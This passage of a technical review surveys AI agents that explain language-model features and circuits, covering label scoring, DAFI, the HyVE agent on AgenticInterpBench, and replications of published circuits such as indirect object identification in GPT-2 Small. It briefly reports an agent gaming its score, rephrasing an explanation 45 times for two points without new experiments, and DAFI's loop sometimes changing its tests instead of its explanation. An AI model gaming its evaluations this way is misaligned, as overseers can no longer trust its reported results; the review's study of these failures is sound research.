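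This suggests that the direction contributes to refusals on that topic, not to refusals in general. But the test covered only a few prompts, and the intervention was strong (a multiplier of -50). Subtracting a random direction of the same size would help show whether this feature was responsible. A steering test on a Spanish feature gave similar evidence. When the researchers increased that feature, the model completed "Hello, my name is" with Carlos and the University of Costa Rica instead of Michael and the University of Iowa.

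### When the score rewards the wrong label

Parkhamchuk and Payne built another agent for Gemma-2-2B and compared it with a strong one-shot method, Delphi. This widely used library from the research group EleutherAI shows a language model examples of text that activates a feature and asks for a description. They first checked 50 of Delphi's labels by hand, and 19 failed at least one of their criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described what triggered a feature that was really about the model's next word, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

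To address these failures, they gave their agent tools to look at weaker activations, write examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature, steer the model, and score its own explanation. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also asked interpretability researchers to label the same features with Neuronpedia's tools. The table gives the average scores on 27 features, in per cent.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
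|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent did slightly worse than the one-shot method, and the human experts did much worse than both. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring method partly explains this. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5 per cent on detection. A researcher's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 per cent. A short, simple label may be easier for a language model to apply to new texts, even if a longer one is more accurate.

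The agent learned to optimize for its score. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain 2 percentage points, without running any more experiments. As the researchers revised its prompt, its labels became more like Delphi's. It also rarely used steering, which the researchers had added to catch features best described by their effect on the output, an estimated 15 per cent or so of all features.

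The sample was small, with 27 features from one layer. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent might do better. Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote the criteria by which they consider the human labels better. But in individual cases the agent found things that Delphi missed. For example, Delphi labeled one feature as responding to the word "on", while the agent correctly connected it with television.

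### DAFI: explaining triggers and effects

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score a feature's effects separately from its triggers. Suppose a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten", and amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A description that mentions only cats or only affectionate words is incomplete. Their agent, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), writes one explanation of what triggers the feature, one of what it promotes, and a third that connects the two.

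The input score has two parts. For activation coverage, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to the explanation, and DAFI measures the fraction that do. For boundary rejection, the model writes similar prompts that fall just outside the explanation, and DAFI measures the fraction that don't activate the feature. The input score is their harmonic mean, so a label has to do well on both:

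$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}\cdot\mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd}}$$

Boundary rejection detects labels that are too narrow, which SAGE's generative accuracy can miss. For such a label, some of the prompts just outside it will activate the feature and lower the score.

For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature on texts that activate it and records the change Δ(*v*) in the model's score for each word or word fragment *v*. It keeps the 30 tokens that rise most (*T⁺*) and the 30 that fall most (*T⁻*):

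$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} c_v\,\Delta(v) - \sum_{v \in T^-} c_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

where *c_v* is 1 if a judge model says that the explanation covers the token and 0 if not. The subtraction penalises explanations so vague that they also cover words the feature suppresses. An earlier version of the score had no such penalty, and broad explanations could score highly on it.

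The functional score is a judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the connection between trigger and effect. A feature passes when both parts of the input score are at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5, and the functional score is at least 4.

If something fails, the agent chooses whether to rewrite one of the explanations, collect new examples, or adjust the strength and position of the intervention, then reruns only the affected steps. It can do this for up to ten rounds, and used about three on average. DAFI also saves successful repairs as "skills", written advice that it can consult when working on later features.

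### DAFI's results

Liu, Li and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from Gemma-2-2B with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the backbone. Refinement raised the number of explanations that passed all the tests from 20 to 200. The average output score rose from 32.5 to 69.5 per cent, and the average input score rose from 83.3 to 93.3 per cent.

They also compared DAFI with SAGE and with Token Change, which describes the tokens whose probabilities change when a feature is amplified. Another baseline was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on the same DeepSeek model with instructions for the task. The Claude Code results cover 25 features, while the others cover 100.

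| Method | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | n/a | n/a | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | n/a | 27.8% | n/a | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.30 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

SAGE's main weakness was boundary rejection, at 72.8 per cent compared with DAFI's 91.2, which fits the suspicion that its labels are often too narrow. Without a budget limit, Claude Code did about as well as DAFI on the input and functional scores but used more than 17 times as many tokens. DAFI's specialised pipeline therefore seems to save a lot of computation without necessarily producing better explanations of what triggers a feature.

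But DAFI has the same advantage here that SAGE had over Neuronpedia. Its loop uses these scores to decide what to fix and when to stop. It keeps the best-scoring round, and the published scores come from that round, so some of the gain may come from lucky tests. After a low score, the agent may also change the test instead of the explanation, for instance by rebuilding the prompts that should activate the feature or replacing the texts it steers on. Even before refinement, DAFI's input score on 100 features was 82.1 per cent, higher than SAGE's final score, so the loop isn't the only reason for its lead.

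Liu, Li and colleagues checked whether the judge was biased toward its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same evidence, matched 87.1 per cent of the judge's pass decisions on output scores and 80.4 per cent on functional scores. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and their pass decisions on the functional explanations matched the judge's for 95 and 92.5 per cent of features. These checks support the judge's ratings, but they don't correct for choosing the best round.

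### Triggers that differ from effects

Both the input and the output explanation passed for 215 of the 250 features. Liu, Li and colleagues sorted these features by how the two explanations were related. In 29.3 per cent of cases, both explanations expressed the same concept. One feature, for example, responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7 per cent, the concepts were different but connected, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7 per cent, they found no clear connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

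If this is right, labels based only on triggers, like SAGE's, usually leave out what the feature does. The exact percentages are less certain, because the two human raters chose the same category for only 70 per cent of the features they checked. For example, "Tourism" and "Malibu" could reasonably count as the same concept.

### Searching without a corpus, and reusing skills

DAFI can also look for triggers without searching a dataset. It puts each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a short template and measures the feature's activation. For one feature, Neuronpedia's examples were mostly the English word "the" and missed triggers that DAFI found, such as the Italian words "nel" and "nella" ("in the") and similar forms in other languages. Another feature didn't respond to any token on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it.

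On 100 features, starting from this search gave a final input score of 88.5 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent when starting from Neuronpedia's examples. For a single feature, the search used 87 per cent fewer input tokens than scanning Neuronpedia's text collection, but for all 100 it used 86 per cent more, because one scan covers every feature. The search is therefore most useful for studying a few features.

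Liu, Li and colleagues had DAFI collect the skills from 120 features and evaluated DAFI on 50 others. The share that passed all tests rose from 58 to 92 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. Most of the gain in the pass rate came within the first 20 features. On a different subject model, Qwen3-1.7B, the skills raised the input score from 75.3 to 80.5 per cent and the output score from 41.7 to 49.0 per cent.

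It isn't clear whether DAFI was learning to understand features or to pass its own tests. The best evidence for understanding comes from an experiment with a different measure, the steering benchmark AxBench. It pairs features with concepts and scores whether amplifying the feature makes a model write about the concept while staying fluent and following instructions. A language model read DAFI's explanations and scores for 500 pairs and selected the features it judged most likely to work. Over the range of possible cut-offs, the selected features scored 23.2 per cent better than the unfiltered set and 30.5 per cent better than those chosen by an existing filter based on output effects. The existing filter therefore did worse than no filter, although it had worked in its original study on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Liu, Li and colleagues caution that differences in the model, judge and steering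 settings could account for the different result.

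## Explaining circuits whose workings are known by construction

SAGE, InterpAgent and DAFI describe features whose purpose nobody knows for certain. The functions in FIND had known correct answers but no internal parts for an agent to explain. In a transformer built around a known program, an agent can patch attention heads and read activations, and researchers can look up what each component does.

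### Compiling a program into a transformer

Most work of this kind starts from RASP, a small programming language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation determines which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, select and aggregate act as an attention head.

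This three-line program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second lets each position read from itself and everything before it, and the third averages the values each position reads, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

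*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights without training. It builds a graph of the program's operations and works out every value each variable can take. It then makes an MLP or attention block for each operation, arranges the blocks in layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. For the running-fraction program, twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the fraction. The first layer's MLP writes `is_x`, an attention head in the second layer writes the fraction, and the other two blocks do nothing.

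The compiled model looks little like a trained one, since most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. An interpretability method might succeed on compiled models simply because they are so tidy, so Lindner and colleagues treat a good result on them as "a minimum bar". They also compressed the models into a smaller residual stream to make them more realistic. On a sorting program, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently switched to a different encoding of the target positions, so the program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

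### Training a realistic model to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train a new transformer to copy the compiled model's internal steps as well as its answers. They assign each variable in the program to a component of the new model, then patch both models in the same way during training. Let *H(b, s, V)* be the compiled model's output on input *b* when variable *V* takes the value it would have on another input *s*. Let *L(b, s, Π(V))* be the new model's output when the component assigned to *V* receives the same treatment. One part of the training loss is

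$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(H(b, s, V),\; L(b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

If *b* is "x a c x" and *s* is "a x c x", the compiled model run on *b* with `is_x` taken from *s* returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The new model must return the same values on *b* when its first MLP's output is replaced with its output on *s*.

This loss alone leaves a loophole, because components with no assigned variable can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that they did, and added a second loss. If *U* is an unassigned component and *y_b* the correct answer for *b*, it is

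$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; L(b, s, U)\big)$$

which penalises the model whenever patching *U* changes the answer. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of patch gave the right output on every validation example. The resulting weights have a distribution close to that of an ordinarily trained model.

Replacing an unassigned component's output with its average had no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes had one. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be entirely true, though they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. An agent that ablates by zeroing could therefore get misleading results even on these models.

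### AgenticInterpBench

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the InterpBench models. They excluded the models of one widely studied circuit because an agent might remember it from the literature. The 84 circuits contain 163 components, or about two each, and the largest has ten. For each component, they traced the corresponding variable in the RASP program, wrote a short note on its role, and chose one of five tags.

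| Tag | Role | Type | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a yes-or-no property of one token | MLP | 15 |
| Mapper | Turns the value at each position into another value | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

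The agent receives the list of components and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It has to return a tag and a one-sentence description for each component, and say what the whole circuit computes.

By these counts, an agent that tagged every MLP as a mapper and every attention head as an aggregator, without running any experiments, would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64 per cent), which is a useful baseline.

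### HyVE on the running-fraction model

HyVE works through a circuit one component at a time. In the model trained on the running-fraction program, the first component is the MLP in layer 0. Khan and colleagues give a full trace of Claude Sonnet 4.6 explaining it.

1. *Observation plan and code.* The agent wrote down what it wanted to characterise, which activations it needed, and what pattern it expected. At this stage the prompt forbids interventions. The agent's code recorded the MLP's output on different tokens. The outputs for "x" differed from those for other tokens by about 2.65, while the outputs for the other tokens differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07.
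2. *Hypothesis.* The agent proposed that the MLP detects whether the token is "x" and writes the answer into the residual stream, in the same way at every position.
3. *Validation plan and code.* The plan was to replace the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another token, and the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so the model's answer changed almost exactly as if the token itself had changed.
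4. *Verdict.* The agent accepted the hypothesis. If the evidence had been ambiguous, the prompt would have told it to refute the hypothesis and say which claim had failed, and the next hypothesis would have had to explain the failure.

HyVE allows three hypotheses per component. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. The agent sees the five tags only after it has finished every component, so it can't shape its hypotheses to fit them. It correctly tagged this MLP as an indicator and correctly described the task as a running proportion of "x" tokens.

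The second component, head 2 in layer 1, is harder to describe. One agent described it as computing the running fraction by attending mostly to positions with "x". The judges gave this half credit, because in the program the head reads from all earlier positions equally. The validation plan that Khan and colleagues show for this head would not have caught the error. The plan was to ablate the head and check whether the effect varied with the running fraction, which it would whether the head attended mostly to "x" or equally to all earlier positions.

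The reference note may also be less reliable about a head's attention pattern than about other points. InterpBench's training compares what happens when a head's whole output is swapped. This determines what information the head passes on, but not how the head arrives at it. If the reference attention pattern comes from the program and not from a measurement on the trained head, an agent that examined the head could in principle describe its attention correctly and still lose credit.

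### Results for four backbones

| Backbone | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | API cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Self-hosted |

Description quality is an average in which a correct description counts 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. No backbone led on every measure. Claude had the best tag accuracy, and Gemini had the best task accuracy at less than a quarter of the cost. Qwen, a much smaller open-weight model, did little better on tags than the 64 per cent achievable from component types alone. Claude's 79 per cent also looks less impressive against that baseline, and the description scores are a better measure of what the agents understood.

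Task accuracy is also less informative than it seems, because a good language model can often guess a short algorithm from five examples without looking inside the network. HyVE's final prompt tells the agent to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms it found. The programs may be unusually easy to guess, too, since GPT-4 wrote 26 of those in InterpBench and the other 59 compiled ones came from TracrBench, a collection also generated with language models.

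### Checking the judges against people

Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score because they considered crediting a false claim about a mechanism more harmful than undervaluing an incomplete one. The rule also limits favouritism, which is a concern because both judge models were also among the backbones tested. On task accuracy, GPT-5.4's answers received 0.73 from the GPT judge and 0.67 from the Gemini judge, while Gemini's answers received 0.90 from the Gemini judge and 0.85 from the GPT judge. Taking the lower score largely cancels this effect, but it may slightly disadvantage Claude, which had no judge from its own family.

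To check the scores, two graduate students rated the outputs of all four backbones on ten tasks with 17 components, without knowing which backbone had written which output. Khan and colleagues again took the lower rating and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The students' agreement with the judges was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions. The students agreed with each other more, at 0.83 and 0.96. These results are good support for using the judges, although the students and the judges worked from the same reference notes and would share any errors in them.

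### Where runs fail between hypothesis and validation

Khan and colleagues rated two intermediate steps on the same 17 components, scoring from 0 to 2 whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observation and whether the validation plan tested that hypothesis. The last column covers the full benchmark.

| Backbone | Hypothesis follows from observation | Plan tests hypothesis | Code runs without error |
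|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The three larger models rarely proposed anything their observations didn't support, and most of their problems came in later steps. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs crashed, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. The crashes mostly came from ordinary programming errors, such as tensors of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because of the start-of-sequence marker.

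An incomplete test usually checks part of a hypothesis and ignores the rest. In a circuit that detects spam keywords, one agent saw that an MLP had high, steady activations and proposed that it detects spam patterns by gathering features from earlier tokens. An MLP can't read from other positions by itself, so the claim was worth testing. But the agent planned to patch the MLP at the spam words and ablate one neuron, and a drop in performance would have shown only that the MLP matters, not that it gathers features from earlier tokens.

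Khan and colleagues conclude that explanations improve when more hypotheses reach a supported verdict, since Claude resolved the most components and had the best tag accuracy. But the comparison covers only four backbones, and some of Claude's supported verdicts may reflect lenient tests, which are easier to pass. The ratings of the plans are also uncertain, because the two human raters agreed only modestly (κ of 0.37).

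### Removing parts of the loop

Two ablations show how much each stage contributes. One removes the observation stage. The other removes validation, so the agent's first hypothesis goes straight into the final answer.

| Backbone | Task accuracy: full / no observation / no validation | Description quality: full / no observation / no validation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 / 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.45 |
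| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.24 |

Validation raised Claude's and Gemini's description scores by 6 or 7 points and their task accuracy by 10 and 14 points. It barely helped GPT-5.4 and Qwen, whose code failed much more often. When Khan and colleagues ran HyVE three times on 31 of the tasks, GPT-5.4's task accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points, so its gain of 3 points could be noise.

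In the version without validation, the agent still chose and ran its own observations, so its explanation was not produced in one shot from fixed evidence. Neither ablation removes both stages. Testing a model that sees only the five examples and the list of components would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

Claude Code ran on the same Claude model as HyVE and had the same information, but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. On 31 tasks, it matched HyVE's task accuracy of 0.77, although HyVE did better on tags and descriptions. Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. HyVE's structure therefore seems to help mainly by making the agent test its claims about the components.

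### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had studied how the model answers prompts such as "42+20+15=" in a single step. For roughly the first half of the network, the token positions don't need to exchange information about the specific numbers. In layers 15 and 16, the final position receives the three numbers from the other positions, and it does the rest of the calculation alone. A model restricted in this way still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the full model got right. Very few attention heads are needed to transfer the numbers, as the restricted model kept 95.5 per cent accuracy after Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers.

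That analysis didn't give a role for each component, so Khan and colleagues worked out reference roles for ten of them with their own interventions on 99 prompts. The three numbers are labelled A, B and C here. Zeroing the output of the head that carries A cut accuracy from 100 to 19 per cent, and zeroing the one that carries B cut it to 37 per cent. Zeroing the main head for C cut it only to 75 per cent, because two other heads also carry C. Zeroing one of those two as well cut accuracy to 41 per cent, and zeroing all three cut it to 12 per cent.

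They deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. The MLP in layer 31 is the clearest case. Under the logit lens, the correct answer was among its top five predictions for 57 per cent of prompts, the strongest signal of any MLP. Yet zeroing this MLP lowered accuracy by only one point.

Three people then rated each agent's descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Rating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
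|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Partly correct | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 1 in layer 16, the second backup for C, is the best example of a refuted claim improving the next one. Claude first proposed that this head was a main carrier of C and predicted that ablating it would greatly reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not drop. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when the other two C heads are missing. It ablated all three together, and accuracy fall as predicted. An agent that looked at the attention pattern only once would probably have settled on the first, wrong description.

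Gemini had the best task accuracy on the compiled circuits but gave the largest number of incorrect descriptions on the natural circuit. It often treated a strong logit-lens signal as proof that a component caused the answer. The exact scores mean little with only ten components from one circuit, but a gap between eight correct descriptions and one is unlikely to be due to chance. This gap suggests that results on the compiled circuits don't predict which backbone will do well on a natural one.

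The agents may also have drawn on findings in their training data. Khan and colleagues say that *All for One* appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the three backbone models, but the paper cites a 2024 study that had already traced two-number arithmetic to attention heads in the same two layers.

### What small compiled circuits leave untested

The compiled circuits can't have backup heads like those in the Llama circuit. InterpBench's first training loss requires the answer to change whenever an assigned component's output is swapped, and a working backup would prevent that change. An agent could therefore do well on AgenticInterpBench even if it assumes that a component does nothing when ablating it alone has no effect. That assumption is wrong for head 1 in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

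Each compiled model also performs only one task, while a component in a language model may serve many. RASP's attention patterns either select a position or don't, and its programs return definite answers. Lindner and colleagues note that real circuits often make some next words more likely and others less so, which RASP can't express. HyVE also receives the list of components in the circuit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could find the circuit itself.

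There is some evidence that trained networks learn programs of this kind. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted RASP programs from small transformers that had learned algorithmic tasks by ordinary training. They often recovered a simple program from models that could handle inputs longer than those in training. This makes compiled circuits a more plausible stand-in for small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, but not for networks trained on general text.

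Making more such models is not easy either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied InterpBench's training method to 30 more programs and kept the 8 that passed its reconstruction check. If the check tends to exclude programs that are hard to train a model to implement, the remaining circuits may be simpler than average.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a different kind of test system, a five-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories. The model's circuits involve concrete ideas from stories, so they are closer to ordinary language than circuits that count tokens. But its neurons mostly track surface syntax, characters' states and simple narrative conventions, and the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or knowledge about the world.

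## Repeating published circuit analyses

The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have known answers, but each belongs to a small model that does a single task. In a March 2026 study, Haklay and colleagues instead used ordinary language models, testing an agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published papers. If the agent's explanations match the published ones, it can presumably do the same work. Researchers also test agents by replication in other fields, including machine learning engineering and astrophysics. The study is mainly a warning, because the test proved unreliable in several ways.

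### How GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object

The best known of the six circuits carries out indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small gets this right. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple rule is enough for the task: find all the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found several groups of attention heads that together do roughly this:

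- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous-token heads copy a trace of the first "John" onto the next word, "went". Induction heads use that trace at the second "John" to signal the same repetition by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the final "to". They pick up the signal and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
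- Name mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers start copying the name only when somebody ablates the regular name movers.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Haklay and colleagues used 18 of them in six groups, leaving out the backup heads.

### The other five circuits

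*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task in Pythia-160M, a small open model. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) looked at how GPT-2 Small completes a range of years. Some attention heads pass the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. The remaining analyses, all from 2024, cover acronyms (García-Carrasco and colleagues), the colours of objects (Merullo and colleagues), and keeping track of which box holds what (Prakash and colleagues).

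| Task | Example | Subject model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → 33 or higher | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → O | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
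| Coloured objects | A list of coloured objects, then a question about the pencil → blue | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in Box F, … Box F contains the" → apple | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

As in AgenticInterpBench, the agent receives the list of components and only has to explain them.

### The agent at work on one head

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It starts with 20 example prompts, the token position to examine, and precomputed logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its instructions require it to use activation patching, invent new prompts, and finish with a single hypothesis that covers most of the dataset.

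Haklay and colleagues show part of a run on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small. In the starting results, the head at the final "to" put most of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything, such as 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver. The logit lens often gave that name a probability above 0.9.

The agent proposed that the head might identify recipients, find "the other person" regardless of the verb, or simply favour names in certain positions. It wrote prompts to tell these ideas apart. One replaced giving with talking ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), and others swapped the order of the names or added a third person.

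The agent concluded that the head finds the person who isn't performing the action and promotes that person's name, but doesn't do the same for companies or celestial bodies. Patching the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16.

After the agent has explained every component, a separate call to Claude Opus 4.1 uses the explanations to group components with similar functions. It does this separately for each token position and runs no new experiments.

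### Three scores for agreement

Haklay and colleagues used three scores to compare the results with the published analyses. Two of them rely on a judge model, GPT-5, to match a description from the agent to the published group description that fits it best.

*Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components for which the judge picks the right group from the agent's description of that component.

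*Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the descriptions of the agent's groups:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1} + \frac{r_2}{n_2} + \cdots + \frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of groups the agent formed, and *n_j* is the number of components in group *j*. The judge matches the description of group *j* to one published group, and *r_j* is the number of components in group *j* that belong to that published group. Suppose the agent groups four heads together and the judge matches their description to the name movers. If three of the four are name movers in the published analysis, the group scores 0.75.

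An algorithm, rather than the judge, computes *component assignment accuracy*. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible match, and the score is the fraction of components that match. If the agent splits the three name movers between two groups, only one of those groups can be paired with the published name movers, so the name movers in the other group don't count as matches.

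These scores can be high even when an agent understands little about the circuit. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so an agent that gave every head that group's description would get a component functionality accuracy of 62.5 per cent. In the greater-than circuit, the two published groups are simply the attention heads and the MLPs. Grouping by token position also reveals part of the published grouping. In the IOI circuit, it separates the previous-token heads from all the others without using any descriptions of what the heads do.

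### A tie with the one-shot system

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system, a fixed pipeline that gave Claude Opus 4.1 the output of every tool on ten prompts. They analysed every component three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. It did about as well as the one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently.

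The comparison was less favourable to the agent than it might seem. The agent's starting evidence covered much of what the one-shot system saw. It mainly added better-chosen patching experiments and prompts from outside the dataset, which mostly show how far a description generalises. The published descriptions concern a component's role in one narrow task, so finding that head 9.9 ignores companies, for example, does not raise the agent's scores.

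### When the published answer is doubtful

Some disagreements with the published analyses may not be the agent's fault. Tigges and colleagues described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

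That doesn't quite refute the label. A head with no preference for the previous token would attend to it most strongly far less than 42 per cent of the time, and the published label concerned IOI prompts, not general text. But the original criteria were loose enough that a head could meet them and still do something else most of the time. Tigges and colleagues included a head if it scored above 10 per cent on a test for the behaviour and ablating it made the model worse at the task.

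The doubts about the entity-tracking circuit are more serious. Its largest group contains the 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Both systems described several of these heads differently, so Haklay and colleagues ran their own tests on 500 prompts. They reported that only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of the prompts. Head 14.13 did so in 2 per cent. When they applied the logit lens to head 24.5, its top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt 66 per cent of the time. The label may still describe what the heads do together, but it is a poor standard for judging descriptions of individual heads. Four of the team, including Haklay, had contributed to the original analysis.

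Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is a separate example of an incomplete label. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover and speculated that it helps the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that its role is more general. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts the model's tendency to repeat "love", which can make "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's predictions for general web text remained.

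An agent that described copy suppression would have given a better explanation than the original paper. The judge would probably still match it to the negative name movers, but the extra accuracy would not raise the agent's score. Wang and colleagues also said that their circuit failed the hardest of their tests, so even the most thoroughly studied analysis is an incomplete reference.

### Scores that ignore the method

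All three scores depend only on the final explanation. An agent that runs careful experiments and an agent that makes a lucky guess get the same scores if they reach the same conclusion. Haklay and colleagues consider the ability to test and refine hypotheses a key advantage of their agent over the one-shot system, but their evaluation doesn't measure it.

The scores can also miss mistakes. In its final report on head 9.9, the agent said that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching it didn't transfer specific names. This conflicts with the agent's own logit-lens results, where the head's output strongly promoted a particular name. In a direct test by Wang and colleagues, each of the three name movers also copied more than 95 per cent of the names it attended to, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching probably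 didn't transfer names because the other two name movers still carried the original one. The agent also speculated, without running any experiment, that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". A judge that only has to choose among six group descriptions would probably still pick the name movers and mark the explanation as correct.

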